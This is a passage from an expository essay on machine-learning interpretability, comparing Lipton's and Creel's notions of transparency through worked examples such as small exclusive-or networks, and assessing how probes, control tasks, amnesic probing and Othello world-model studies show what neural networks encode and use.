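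Visible weights also made people worse at noticing mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

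Much later work uses "simulatability" in a different sense from Lipton's. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given explanations of them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses and found that LIME helped people predict a classifier's outputs on tabular data. LIME's users do not step through any of the classifier's calculations, so this result does not measure simulatability in Lipton's sense. Some researchers have replaced the human participants with language models, which can bypass the explanations, according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

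The most informative recent experiment also tests explanations, but ones simple enough to work through by hand. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to judge wine quality and mushroom edibility from six attributes each, then fitted either decision trees of depth two or three or linear models with three or six weights to imitate the networks. The 340 participants saw trees, weights, or trees on some trials and weights on others. They predicted the network's output over 40 trials, and over another 40 they tried to reverse it by changing one attribute. Both sessions included some trials without an explanation.

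People predicted the mushroom network's answer correctly 78.7 per cent of the time when they could see the tree, 63.9 per cent when they had to remember it, and 65.6 per cent when they could see the weights instead. For wine, seeing the tree again helped (74.8 per cent against 63.9), but people remembered the weights better, scoring 72.3 per cent from memory. People found it harder to reverse the network's answer, succeeding on wine 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with trees.

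These scores understate how well the participants did, because the experimenters chose cases in which the simple model agreed with the network only 90 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90. If slips were equally common whether or not the tree was right, a score of 78.7 means that people followed it correctly about 86 per cent of the time. That is respectable for members of the public, although it is still one mistake in seven on a task of at most three comparisons, and a further 300 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part. An assessor would also want to know about the network, but the participants simulated only the tree.

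### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In Lipton's examples, a question in a decision tree picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model represents how strongly an input is associated with the outcome.

The inputs must themselves mean something, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained networks to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man and fitted decision trees to imitate them. It then showed 50 people one of these trees and asked which action the tree would choose in various situations. One worked example takes three comparisons. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is less than 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is less than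 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path, so it is easy to simulate. But the 16 features are numbers that a neural network computed from the screen, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. It does not arise in the moon-landing game they also tested, because its inputs are known quantities such as velocity and angle.

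A model with clear inputs can still have misleading weights. Lipton warns that the weight connecting vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Suppose 1,000 people are split evenly between old and young, and the old are much more likely to get vaccinated.

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people who caught flu | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
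| Young people who caught flu | 4 of 100 (4%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Everyone who caught flu | 84 of 500 (16.8%) | 54 of 500 (10.8%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination will give it a weight of +6 percentage points, because vaccinated people caught flu more often overall. If the model also has age as an input, the weight becomes −6 points, midway between the differences of −10 among the old and −2 among the young. Both weights correctly describe the same data. The first means that vaccinated people caught flu more often, and a reader who takes it to mean that vaccination causes flu has an intuitive but false explanation.

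In logistic regression, even the size of a weight is hard to interpret. Suppose an input has a weight of 1 and increases by 1. If the model's total was 0, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but if it was 4, the output rises only from 0.982 to 0.993. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) proposes a test of whether people can cope with this. Participants see a small model and its output for one case, then say in which direction and by how much the output will move when one input changes. To check decomposability more generally, an assessor could ask for a plain description of each part and then ask the same two questions. The flu example suggests also refitting the model with inputs added or removed to see whether the descriptions still hold.

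Creel complains that Lipton does not say what kind of explanation is good enough. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, decomposability counts to some extent in favour of deep networks, because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people can understand, whereas linear models often need elaborate hand-made inputs to perform as well. This advantage applies only to the inputs, and decomposability also covers parameters and calculations. Knowing what a pixel represents does not explain any of the 100 weights by which the digit-reading network multiplies it.

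### Algorithmic transparency

Lipton's third criterion, algorithmic transparency, is about the learning algorithm. He says that for linear models, we understand the shape of the error surface, which is how the training error depends on the weights, and we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new datasets.

A model with a single weight, w, shows what this involves. Its prediction is w times the input. Suppose the training data contain two examples, an input of 1 with the correct output 2, and an input of 2 with the correct output 3. The total squared error is (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)², or 5w² − 16w + 13. The graph of this error is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 1.6. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w downhill by a fraction of the slope, which is 10w − 16. If the fraction is 0.01, each step reduces the distance from 1.6 by 10%. We can therefore work out, without running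 the training, that if w starts at zero it will be within 0.01 of the solution after 50 steps.

The guarantee of a unique solution fails when one input only repeats another, which Lipton does not mention. If the data include a person's height in both inches and centimetres, for example, many combinations of weights give the same predictions, so there is no unique solution. To check algorithmic transparency, an assessor should therefore ask for the proof and its assumptions, and check whether the data satisfy them. Repeating the training from different starting weights can disprove uniqueness but cannot prove it.

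Lipton values this kind of assurance for systems that retrain themselves automatically on new data. In 2016 he thought that deep learning could not provide it, and that nobody could guarantee in advance that its training methods would work on a new problem. Even where the assurance exists, it covers only the training. Both flu models reach unique solutions, but they give vaccination opposite weights, and the proof doesn't show which model to use.

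The phrase "algorithmic transparency" also has other meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists Lipton's three criteria, but applies the phrase to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. This meaning concerns the learned algorithm, and a model could satisfy it without any guarantee about how training will turn out.

### How the six standards compare

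| Standard | What it applies to | What it requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency (Creel) | The system as a whole | Knowing which algorithm it carries out | State the rules and try them on new and odd inputs |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | The program's parts and their relations | Knowing how they carry out the algorithm | Predict the effect of changing a part, or trace an error to its source |
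| Run transparency (Creel) | One occasion | Knowing what happened, on which hardware and data | Reconstruct the run from records, including where the data came from |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | The model as a whole | Being able to do every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time | Time people working by hand |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Each input, parameter and calculation | Having an intuitive explanation of it | Ask for a description, then change the part |
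| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | The learning algorithm | Knowing the error surface and what training guarantees | Examine the proof and whether its assumptions hold |

Creel thinks simulatability improves on Humphreys's account of transparency because it sets a time limit and lets people work through calculations instead of lines of code. But she also thinks it shares a weakness of his account, since tracing one path does not make the whole model transparent. She adds that Lipton's wording doesn't specify whether a person must be able to trace one path or all of them.

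The objection is strongest against models that branch. Someone who follows one path through the tree of depth 20 sees 20 of its million questions, and tracing every path, at 100 seconds each, would take more than three years. An assessor who chooses the inputs can avoid being shown only the easy paths, but will still see very little of the tree. The objection hardly matters for a five-input linear model, because every prediction uses the same five weights and one trace shows the entire calculation.

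Creel's remedy is structural transparency, which she thinks captures the best features of both simulatability and decomposability. Her claim is partly convincing for decomposability, which asks for an explanation of each part separately and so can miss faults in how the parts are combined. For example, the discrepancy that Lesgourgues traced to CAMB's handling of reionisation came from doing two calculations in the wrong order, and explaining each calculation by itself would not have revealed it.

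Creel's claim nevertheless leaves out Lipton's limit on human time. A programmer who understands every line of a merge sort program has structural transparency, but sorting 1,000 numbers by hand could take her close to 10,000 comparisons, or nearly 14 hours. The omission is odd, since Creel praises Lipton for the limit and criticises Humphreys for ignoring how long a trace would take. Some people need the limit, such as the defence lawyer Slack and colleagues describe, who wants to verify that a computer calculated her client's risk score correctly. The developer's understanding of the code doesn't help her unless she can do the calculation herself before the hearing.

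The claim also leaves out the requirement that inputs be meaningful. An engineer could know exactly how the Ms. Pac-Man tree's code works and which action the tree will select for any 16 input numbers, and still not know what feature 13 is. It would be more accurate to say that structural transparency overlaps with Lipton's first two criteria than that it absorbs them.

Functional transparency is close to simulatability because both concern the whole system, but a person can know a system's rule and still apply it badly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked people to predict an AI's outputs and to state its decision rule. Among people given explanations that were 85 per cent correct, 17 stated the rule correctly, but only 8 of them predicted the outputs with an accuracy of at least 0.8. Among those given fully correct explanations, 12 of the 14 who stated the rule correctly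 reached that accuracy.

Functional transparency covers two algorithms, and Creel notes that Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns only one of them, the learning algorithm. Even for that algorithm, the two standards correspond only loosely. Someone who can write down the gradient descent rule that a system uses knows its learning algorithm, and so has functional transparency about it. Lipton's standard also requires knowing what the algorithm is certain to achieve, which we cannot learn from the rule alone.

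The two schemes also disagree about LIME. What Creel counts as partial functional transparency, Lipton places among post-hoc explanations, outside transparency altogether.

None of Lipton's criteria corresponds to run transparency, because they concern a model and its training, not the machine that runs it. Simulatability can still help expose a bad run, because someone who repeats the calculation by hand will notice if the computer gave a different answer.

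## Identifying the algorithm, the code and the run in a trained neural network

Creel's three forms of transparency assume that a system has code. In a sorting program, it is obvious what the code is. In a trained neural network, "the code" could mean either the software that runs the network, which people wrote, or the weights, which training produced. Anyone assessing a claim that a network is structurally transparent has to establish which is meant, because the claim is often true only of the software.

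### Two networks for exclusive-or

The difference is easiest to see in networks small enough to read. Exclusive-or is a function of two bits, a and b, that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. Two small networks both compute it:

- Network A outputs max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1).
- Network B outputs max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

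Each "max" is a unit in the middle layer, and the output unit combines the two results.

| a | b | Activations in A | Output of A | Activations in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute the same *function*, meaning which output goes with which input, as long as the inputs are bits, but they use different *algorithms*. Network A adds the bits and subtracts 2 if both are 1. Network B computes a − b and b − a, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds the two.

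The *weights* differ too. In network A, both middle units multiply a and b by 1, and one of them also subtracts 1. A constant like this is called a bias, and training sets it along with the weights. The output unit multiplies the two activations by 1 and −2. In network B, one middle unit multiplies a by 1 and b by −1, and the other multiplies a by −1 and b by 1. Network B has no biases, and its output unit adds the two activations.

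A *run* is one use of a network, such as network A's calculation for a = 1 and b = 1 on a particular laptop this morning, which produced activations of 2 and 1.

Someone who knows only the function cannot tell which algorithm a network uses. Testing fractions would separate networks A and B, but only because their functions differ when the inputs are not bits. For a = b = 0.5, network A gives 1 and network B gives 0. A third network, which outputs 2 · max(0, a − b) − max(0, a) + max(0, b), agrees with network B for every pair of numbers that are zero or more. For 5 and 3, for example, both give 2. No test on such numbers would reveal that the third network uses a different algorithm, which starts from b − a and adds 2(a − b) if a is larger.

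Knowing the algorithm is not enough to determine the weights either. If we double the weights going into one of network B's middle units and halve the weight coming out of it, every output stays the same, and it would be odd to say that the algorithm had changed. The units of a ten-unit layer can also be listed in 3,628,800 different orders, each with a different table of weights and the same behaviour.

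We may learn even less from a record of one run. When a = 0 and b = 0, the two activations are 0 in both networks, so they don't show which network was run.

### If the software is the code

Creel introduces neural networks through the perceptron, a simple predecessor of today's networks that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two binary inputs and both weights set to 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR (1 if at least one input is 1).

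No choice of weights and threshold gives exclusive-or. Two zeros give a total of 0, which must not exceed the threshold, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either bit alone has to produce a 1. The sum of the two weights then exceeds it as well, so two 1s also produce a 1, where exclusive-or requires a 0. This is why networks A and B need a middle layer.

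Mathematicians have proved what perceptrons can compute and learn, but Creel says such results rarely apply to the deep networks used in science and industry. These have many more layers, mix different kinds of unit, leave many units unconnected, and use more techniques to prevent overfitting. For the smaller deep networks, she counts tracing every unit's response as a way of knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, but she thinks functional transparency is still missing.

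The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard draws a similar division. He interprets Creel's structural opacity as a matter of software and her run opacity as a matter of hardware. He classifies the opacity of neural networks as functional, both in how they make predictions and in how training produced them, and leaves the other two forms aside.

A preprint from Radboud University, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), calls it "inappropriate at best" to claim that nobody knows how artificial neural networks work. It argues that people know the networks' mechanistic structure, what they are for, and which function they are supposed to approximate, because people designed and built them. All of this is true of networks A and B. But both have two inputs, two middle units and one output, and both are for computing exclusive-or, so a person could know all of this without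 knowing which of the two algorithms was in use.

Knowing the software does matter. Suppose the program that executes the networks has a fault and ignores biases. Network A then outputs 0, −1, −1 and −2 for the four pairs of bits, while network B, which has no biases, still works correctly. An engineer who studied only the weights would find nothing wrong with either network. This resembles the fault in Creel's example of Python's integration functions.

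However, it is hard to see how the software could be all of the code. If we keep network A's middle layer and change only the two weights of its output unit, the same program carries out three different functions:

| Output weights | Function |
|---|---|
| 1 and −2 | Exclusive-or |
| 1 and −1 | OR |
| 0 and 1 | AND |

The software contains nothing specific to exclusive-or, so knowing how the software works is not enough to know how the network computes exclusive-or. The software loads the weights as it loads any other data. Creel puts knowledge of input data under run transparency, so on a strict reading, discovering what the weights do increases the network's run transparency. That seems wrong, because the weights stay the same from one run to the next.

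### If the weights are the code

If we treat the weights as the code, a large network will usually be opaque to us both functionally and structurally. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which concerns the use of AI in mathematics, illustrates this with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer program that checked 1,834 basic cases, each a graph. If a deep network did the checking instead, we might know which graph it was processing at any moment, but generally not how it was evaluating that graph. We could look up the value of any weight, but the paper describes this as a trivial kind of transparency.

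Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes the argument in Creel's terms, though he calls functional transparency "algorithmic". He accepts that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight can be inspected, even when there are billions. But in general nobody can interpret the mathematics to show how the parts interact and contribute to the output. Duede says it is impossible to know which algorithm the network carries out because the algorithm developed autonomously during training. It is therefore also unclear how the weights carry it out, so the network lacks structural transparency too.

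His conclusion is plausible for large networks, but the reason he gives cannot be the right one. If training happened to produce the weights of network B, nobody would have designed the algorithm, but a reader could still work it out in a few minutes. Creel claims only that a program *may* be functionally opaque if its algorithm developed this way.

The inference from functional to structural opacity is more convincing, since it is hard to know how weights carry out an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is.

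Creel's text also gives some support to treating the weights as the code. She says that a map of a deep network's parts would be insufficient because the neurons are so small and so many, which treats the neurons, rather than the functions of the software, as the parts. She also says we do not know how much each neuron contributed to the result. By her definitions that is a question about structure, though she classifies it as a lack of functional transparency.

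Whether representation analysis can add to structural transparency depends on what counts as the code. If the code is the software, engineers already know it or can read it, and examining activations tells them little more about it. The claim that representation analysis provides structural transparency would then be empty. If the code is the weights, the claim means that researchers can find out how particular units and weights carry out the learned algorithm, which they might fail to do.

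Suppose a researcher reports that one of network A's middle units is active only when both bits are 1, and that its role is to cancel the 2 that comes from adding them. If this structural claim is true, fixing that unit's activation at 0 should change the output for two 1s from 0 to 2 and leave the other three outputs unchanged, and it does. Fixing the second unit of network B at 0 instead changes the output for a = 0 and b = 1 from 1 to 0. Nobody could have predicted either result from the software alone. An assessor should therefore treat a structural claim about a trained network as a claim about its weights, and check separately whether the software executes them correctly.

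*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede 2023) raises the further question of whether the parts of a network represent individual aspects of the thing it models. In a linear model of basketball players, for example, one parameter corresponds to height. Duede concludes that scientists have no good general reason to believe that the units and layers of deep networks correspond to the world in this way. He thinks opacity prevents us from settling the matter by direct inspection, but allows that theory or experiments might provide evidence.

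Structural transparency does not require knowing what the inputs represent. A person can see that network B's first unit responds when a is larger than b, and what the output unit does with the result, without knowing that a and b are light switches. Lipton's decomposability is stricter on this point because it requires the inputs to mean something to the reader.

Duede does not think scientists always need to examine a network's internals. He describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric property, found the three that mattered most, and used these to formulate a conjecture. The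 sensitivities revealed something about the function the network had learned, but not which algorithm computed it or how the weights carried it out. That was enough, because the mathematicians only needed the network to help them find a conjecture, which they could then try to prove without it.

### What makes the learned algorithm hard to read

Søgaard considers five properties of deep networks that people have blamed for their opacity: the networks are large, they calculate with continuous values, they are nonlinear, their internal values have no assigned meaning ("instrumentality"), and they learn from small batches of examples presented in sequence ("incrementality").

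He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. He distinguishes this from not knowing how training produced the weights, as does *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026).

To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that people can understand and checks whether they still can. Removing the property from a deep network would be a poor test, because the network might stay opaque for some other reason. He starts with a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines a separate probability for each input as if the inputs were unrelated.

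His example of a transparent tree computes exclusive-or. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. If a stands for "red" and b for "box", networks A and B give the same four outputs. The tree uses yet another algorithm, which tests the colour and then the shape.

| Property | Søgaard's main test case | Enough for inference-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree or naive Bayes classifier with millions of parameters | Yes |
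| Continuity | A small naive Bayes classifier, which already works with probabilities | No |
| Nonlinearity | A small decision tree, which is already nonlinear | No |
| Instrumentality | A small tree that tests a combined quantity, such as mass | No |
| Incrementality | Identical networks, one trained and one set at random | No |

Søgaard uses film reviews to argue that a huge naive Bayes classifier can be opaque, though many machine-learning researchers would call it transparent because one can look at its inputs one at a time. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can see why the classifier calls it positive. A 100-word review might contain eight and four. As reviews get longer, the words that matter eventually become too many for anyone to hold in mind, even though each is simple.

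His argument about nonlinearity includes a chain of two simple threshold rules as an example of the kind of function that units in a network compute. The example is slightly inaccurate, because the outputs of his rules jump at the thresholds, whereas max(0, x) never jumps. Networks A and B are better examples. They are nonlinear, since they compute exclusive-or, which no linear function can do, and a person can still understand them completely.

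This matters for another classification of opacity, by the philosopher John Zerilli. He calls a model fathomable if a person can grasp all of it at once, and intelligible if its parts can be inspected and interpreted, even if the whole can't be grasped at once. Zerilli says that linear models remain intelligible at any size. Søgaard takes him to mean that nonlinear models are not intelligible, and objects that some nonlinear rules are obvious, such as one that outputs "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Zerilli's statement does not strictly imply this, since linearity could be sufficient for intelligibility without being necessary. But an assessor who used linearity as the test would wrongly reject networks A and B. Duede, who thinks Zerilli's distinctions mirror Creel's, gives random forests as an example of complex linear models, but they combine many decision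 trees and are not linear, which is another reason not to rely on this test.

Søgaard's argument about instrumentality is weaker. He argues that a hidden unit is no more mysterious than mass, which combines volume and density, and that a tree does not become opaque because it tests an object's mass. But mass already has a name and a meaning. A hidden unit is more like feature 13 in the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Anyone can follow that tree, but nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. Søgaard would presumably reply that feature 13 is obscure because a large network computes it from the screen, which again makes size the cause.

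The verdict also depends on what one wants to know. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that the philosopher Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Søgaard suspects that the worry about meaningless internal values underlies the second kind. Someone who knew network B's algorithm but not that its inputs were switches would have functional transparency in Creel's sense, and might still be said not to know what the network had learned about the world.

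Incrementality is the property that bears on Duede's argument. Training begins from random weights, so there is a tiny chance that a network starts with exactly the weights that another network learned from millions of examples. The two networks must be equally hard to understand. Whether a person can read the algorithm in a network's weights therefore does not depend on how the weights came about.

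One could object that the five properties cause opacity in combination. Søgaard answers that other models combine several of them, and that some of these models, such as random forests trained on a stream of data, usually count as transparent. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that size alone is enough to make any model opaque. His better answer is that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. He offers this as a hypothesis and admits he cannot prove that size is the only source of opacity.

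The hypothesis may fail for small models that compute for a long time. One simple rule halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the rule until the result is 1 takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 steps from 27. The rule fits into a sentence, but knowing it does not make clear why 27 takes so many more steps than 26. A small network that repeatedly took its own output as input could be puzzling in the same way. Lipton's simulatability already distinguishes the size of a model from the length of its computation, and an account of opacity probably needs both.

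If Søgaard is right about size, the difficulty lies in the weights, because much the same short program can run a network with two middle units or two million. He recommends summarising large networks with smaller models, which means compromising between brevity and faithfulness. Removing parameters does not shrink a large network enough. Even if 19 out of 20 can go with little loss of accuracy, a network with a million parameters still has 50,000 left. A much smaller model trained to imitate the large one's outputs can summarise its function, but may use a different algorithm. For example, a model trained to reproduce network A's answers for the four pairs of bits could end up with network B's weights. It would match every answer, but a researcher who read its weights would be wrong about how network A works.

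## Judging what a probe shows

Researchers who cannot read a large network's weights often train probes on its activations instead. They can easily overrate a successful probe, because the network may never use the information the probe finds, and part of the probe's success may come from its own training.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps track of tense. She collects sentences, labels each one as past or not past, runs the model on them and records the activations h at one layer, often at the last word. She then trains a probe on some of the sentences. The usual choice is

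p = σ(w · h + b)

This probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by its weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to turn the total into a probability. With h = (3, 1), w = (1, −2) and b = 1, the total is 2, so the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is in the past tense. Training changes only w and b, not the model's own weights.

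Next she tests the probe on sentences it was not trained on. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which probes Japanese-English models, trains on 70 per cent of the examples, tests on the other 30, and averages the results over five random seeds. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Plain accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. If 86 per cent of words are not part of a name, a probe that labels every word "not a name" is right 86 per cent of the time.

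She still has to compare the probe with a control, to find out how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. She also has to intervene on the activations, to see whether the model's output changes the way it would if the model used the property.

### How the choices can mislead

A probe can succeed at layers that have little to do with the behaviour in question. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes to distinguish between tasks using the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe that read all 4,096 activations succeeded at every layer, because words such as "True" and "and" revealed the task. But interventions had an effect only around layer 5. A weaker probe, which read a single number, narrowed the search to the first 16 layers but could not pinpoint layer 5.

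A probe can also take a shortcut by relying on accidental patterns in its dataset. Researchers have trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and some presented the result as a way to extract a language model's "internal belief". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount that the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found problems with how these probes generalised, and that other researchers then built new datasets to address them. Held-out examples from the same dataset as the training examples are a weak test because they share the same accidental patterns.

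A linear probe may miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, can find such information, but it can also compute the property on its own from simpler information in the activations.

### Selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this second risk. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because these tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

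| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained context layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear one are equally accurate, but the nonlinear probe can memorise almost any tag assigned to a word. It also often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it separately detected that a word was a name and that it ended in "s", and that the probe, not ELMo, combined the two.

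The last row of the table shows that a probe can reach 96.3 per cent accuracy on an untrained layer, which has learned nothing about how words behave in context. Reporting 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second layer without this comparison would therefore be very misleading. The two layers differ much more in selectivity, by almost 11 points.

Selectivity is still an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not look much like language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control, so the best solution is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A possible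 reason is that activations usually identify the word, which is enough for a probe to learn even a random tag.

One alternative is description length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words individually scores badly even if its accuracy is high.

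An assessor who sees a selectivity score should ask how the researchers assigned the random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says only that a control task assigns random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word received its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on held-out data, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. Hewitt and Liang's control is informative because each word keeps the same label, which the probe can memorise.

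The control should also match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and records whether the model then recovers the answer. Its probes predict from a state whether copying it will succeed. Copies of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on the same labels, shuffled among states from the same position. It scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a success above a failure. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that successful and unsuccessful states differ in some way other than position, though the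 difference a probe detects need not be what makes the copy succeed.

### Information that a network never uses

Suppose a network's middle layer has two units, with activations u and v that are each 0 or 1, and the network outputs u. The probe p = σ(10v − 5) gives 0.993 when v is 1 and 0.007 when v is 0, so it identifies v correctly every time. But the output unit multiplies v by zero, so changing v never changes the output.

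Refining the probe would not reveal this, because the probe already correctly identifies what the activations contain. *Use and usability* (2026) likewise argues that if a state in one brain area cannot influence the rest of the system, it plays no role in producing the organism's behaviour, even if an observer could easily decode it.

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose that u and v were equal in every example the researcher collected. The probe's training data would then not distinguish them, and the probe might learn p = σ(5u + 5v − 5), which is also right every time. To erase v, she removes the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction, (1, 1). Both (1, 1) and (0, 0) then become (0, 0), so the network's output is always 0. If half the examples had u = 1, the network now gets that half wrong. She would conclude that the network had been using v, though it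 had used only u. Examples in which u and v differ would have prevented the mistake.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned the idea of erasing a property into a general test. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context and whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

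| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
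| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell where phrases end with 83 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model's word predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. When they supplied the correct fine-grained part-of-speech tags again and retrained the final step, the model's accuracy returned to 92.7 per cent, which suggests that losing the tag information caused most of the drop.

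Elazar and colleagues' evidence that grammatical dependency matters for word prediction is less persuasive than it looks. Accuracy fell by 87 points when they removed dependency information, but removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered it by almost 82 points, so only about five points can be due to dependency. They also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, though six properties are too few to settle whether one exists.

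BERT may still use phrase endings. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. The difference is small, but it suggests that BERT does use phrase endings. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use them at an earlier layer than the one they tested.

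The removal method can take out too little or too much. A nonlinear probe may still find the property after every linear trace of it is gone, and the removed directions may also have carried other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore repeats the experiments with two newer methods that are expected to remove the property more precisely.

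### Changing a property

Another test is to change the encoded property and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. The best-known example concerns Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Nonlinear probes could recover the positions of the discs from its activations better than linear probes could. The experimenters then altered the encoded board, and in certain situations this let them control the network's behaviour.

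The advantage of nonlinear probes depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) labelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". With these labels, linear probes worked, and adding simple vectors to the activations was enough to control the network's behaviour.

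Exclusive-or explains how a change of labels can make such a difference. Suppose one activation is 1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move, and another is 1 when it is black's turn. The disc is black when the two activations are equal. No linear probe can compute this function, which is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, so a linear probe for "black" would fail even if one for "mine" were perfect. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is absent or unused. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* states that a property must be decodable to have a causal role. This is true only if "decodable" covers every kind of probe, not just the linear ones trained in that paper.

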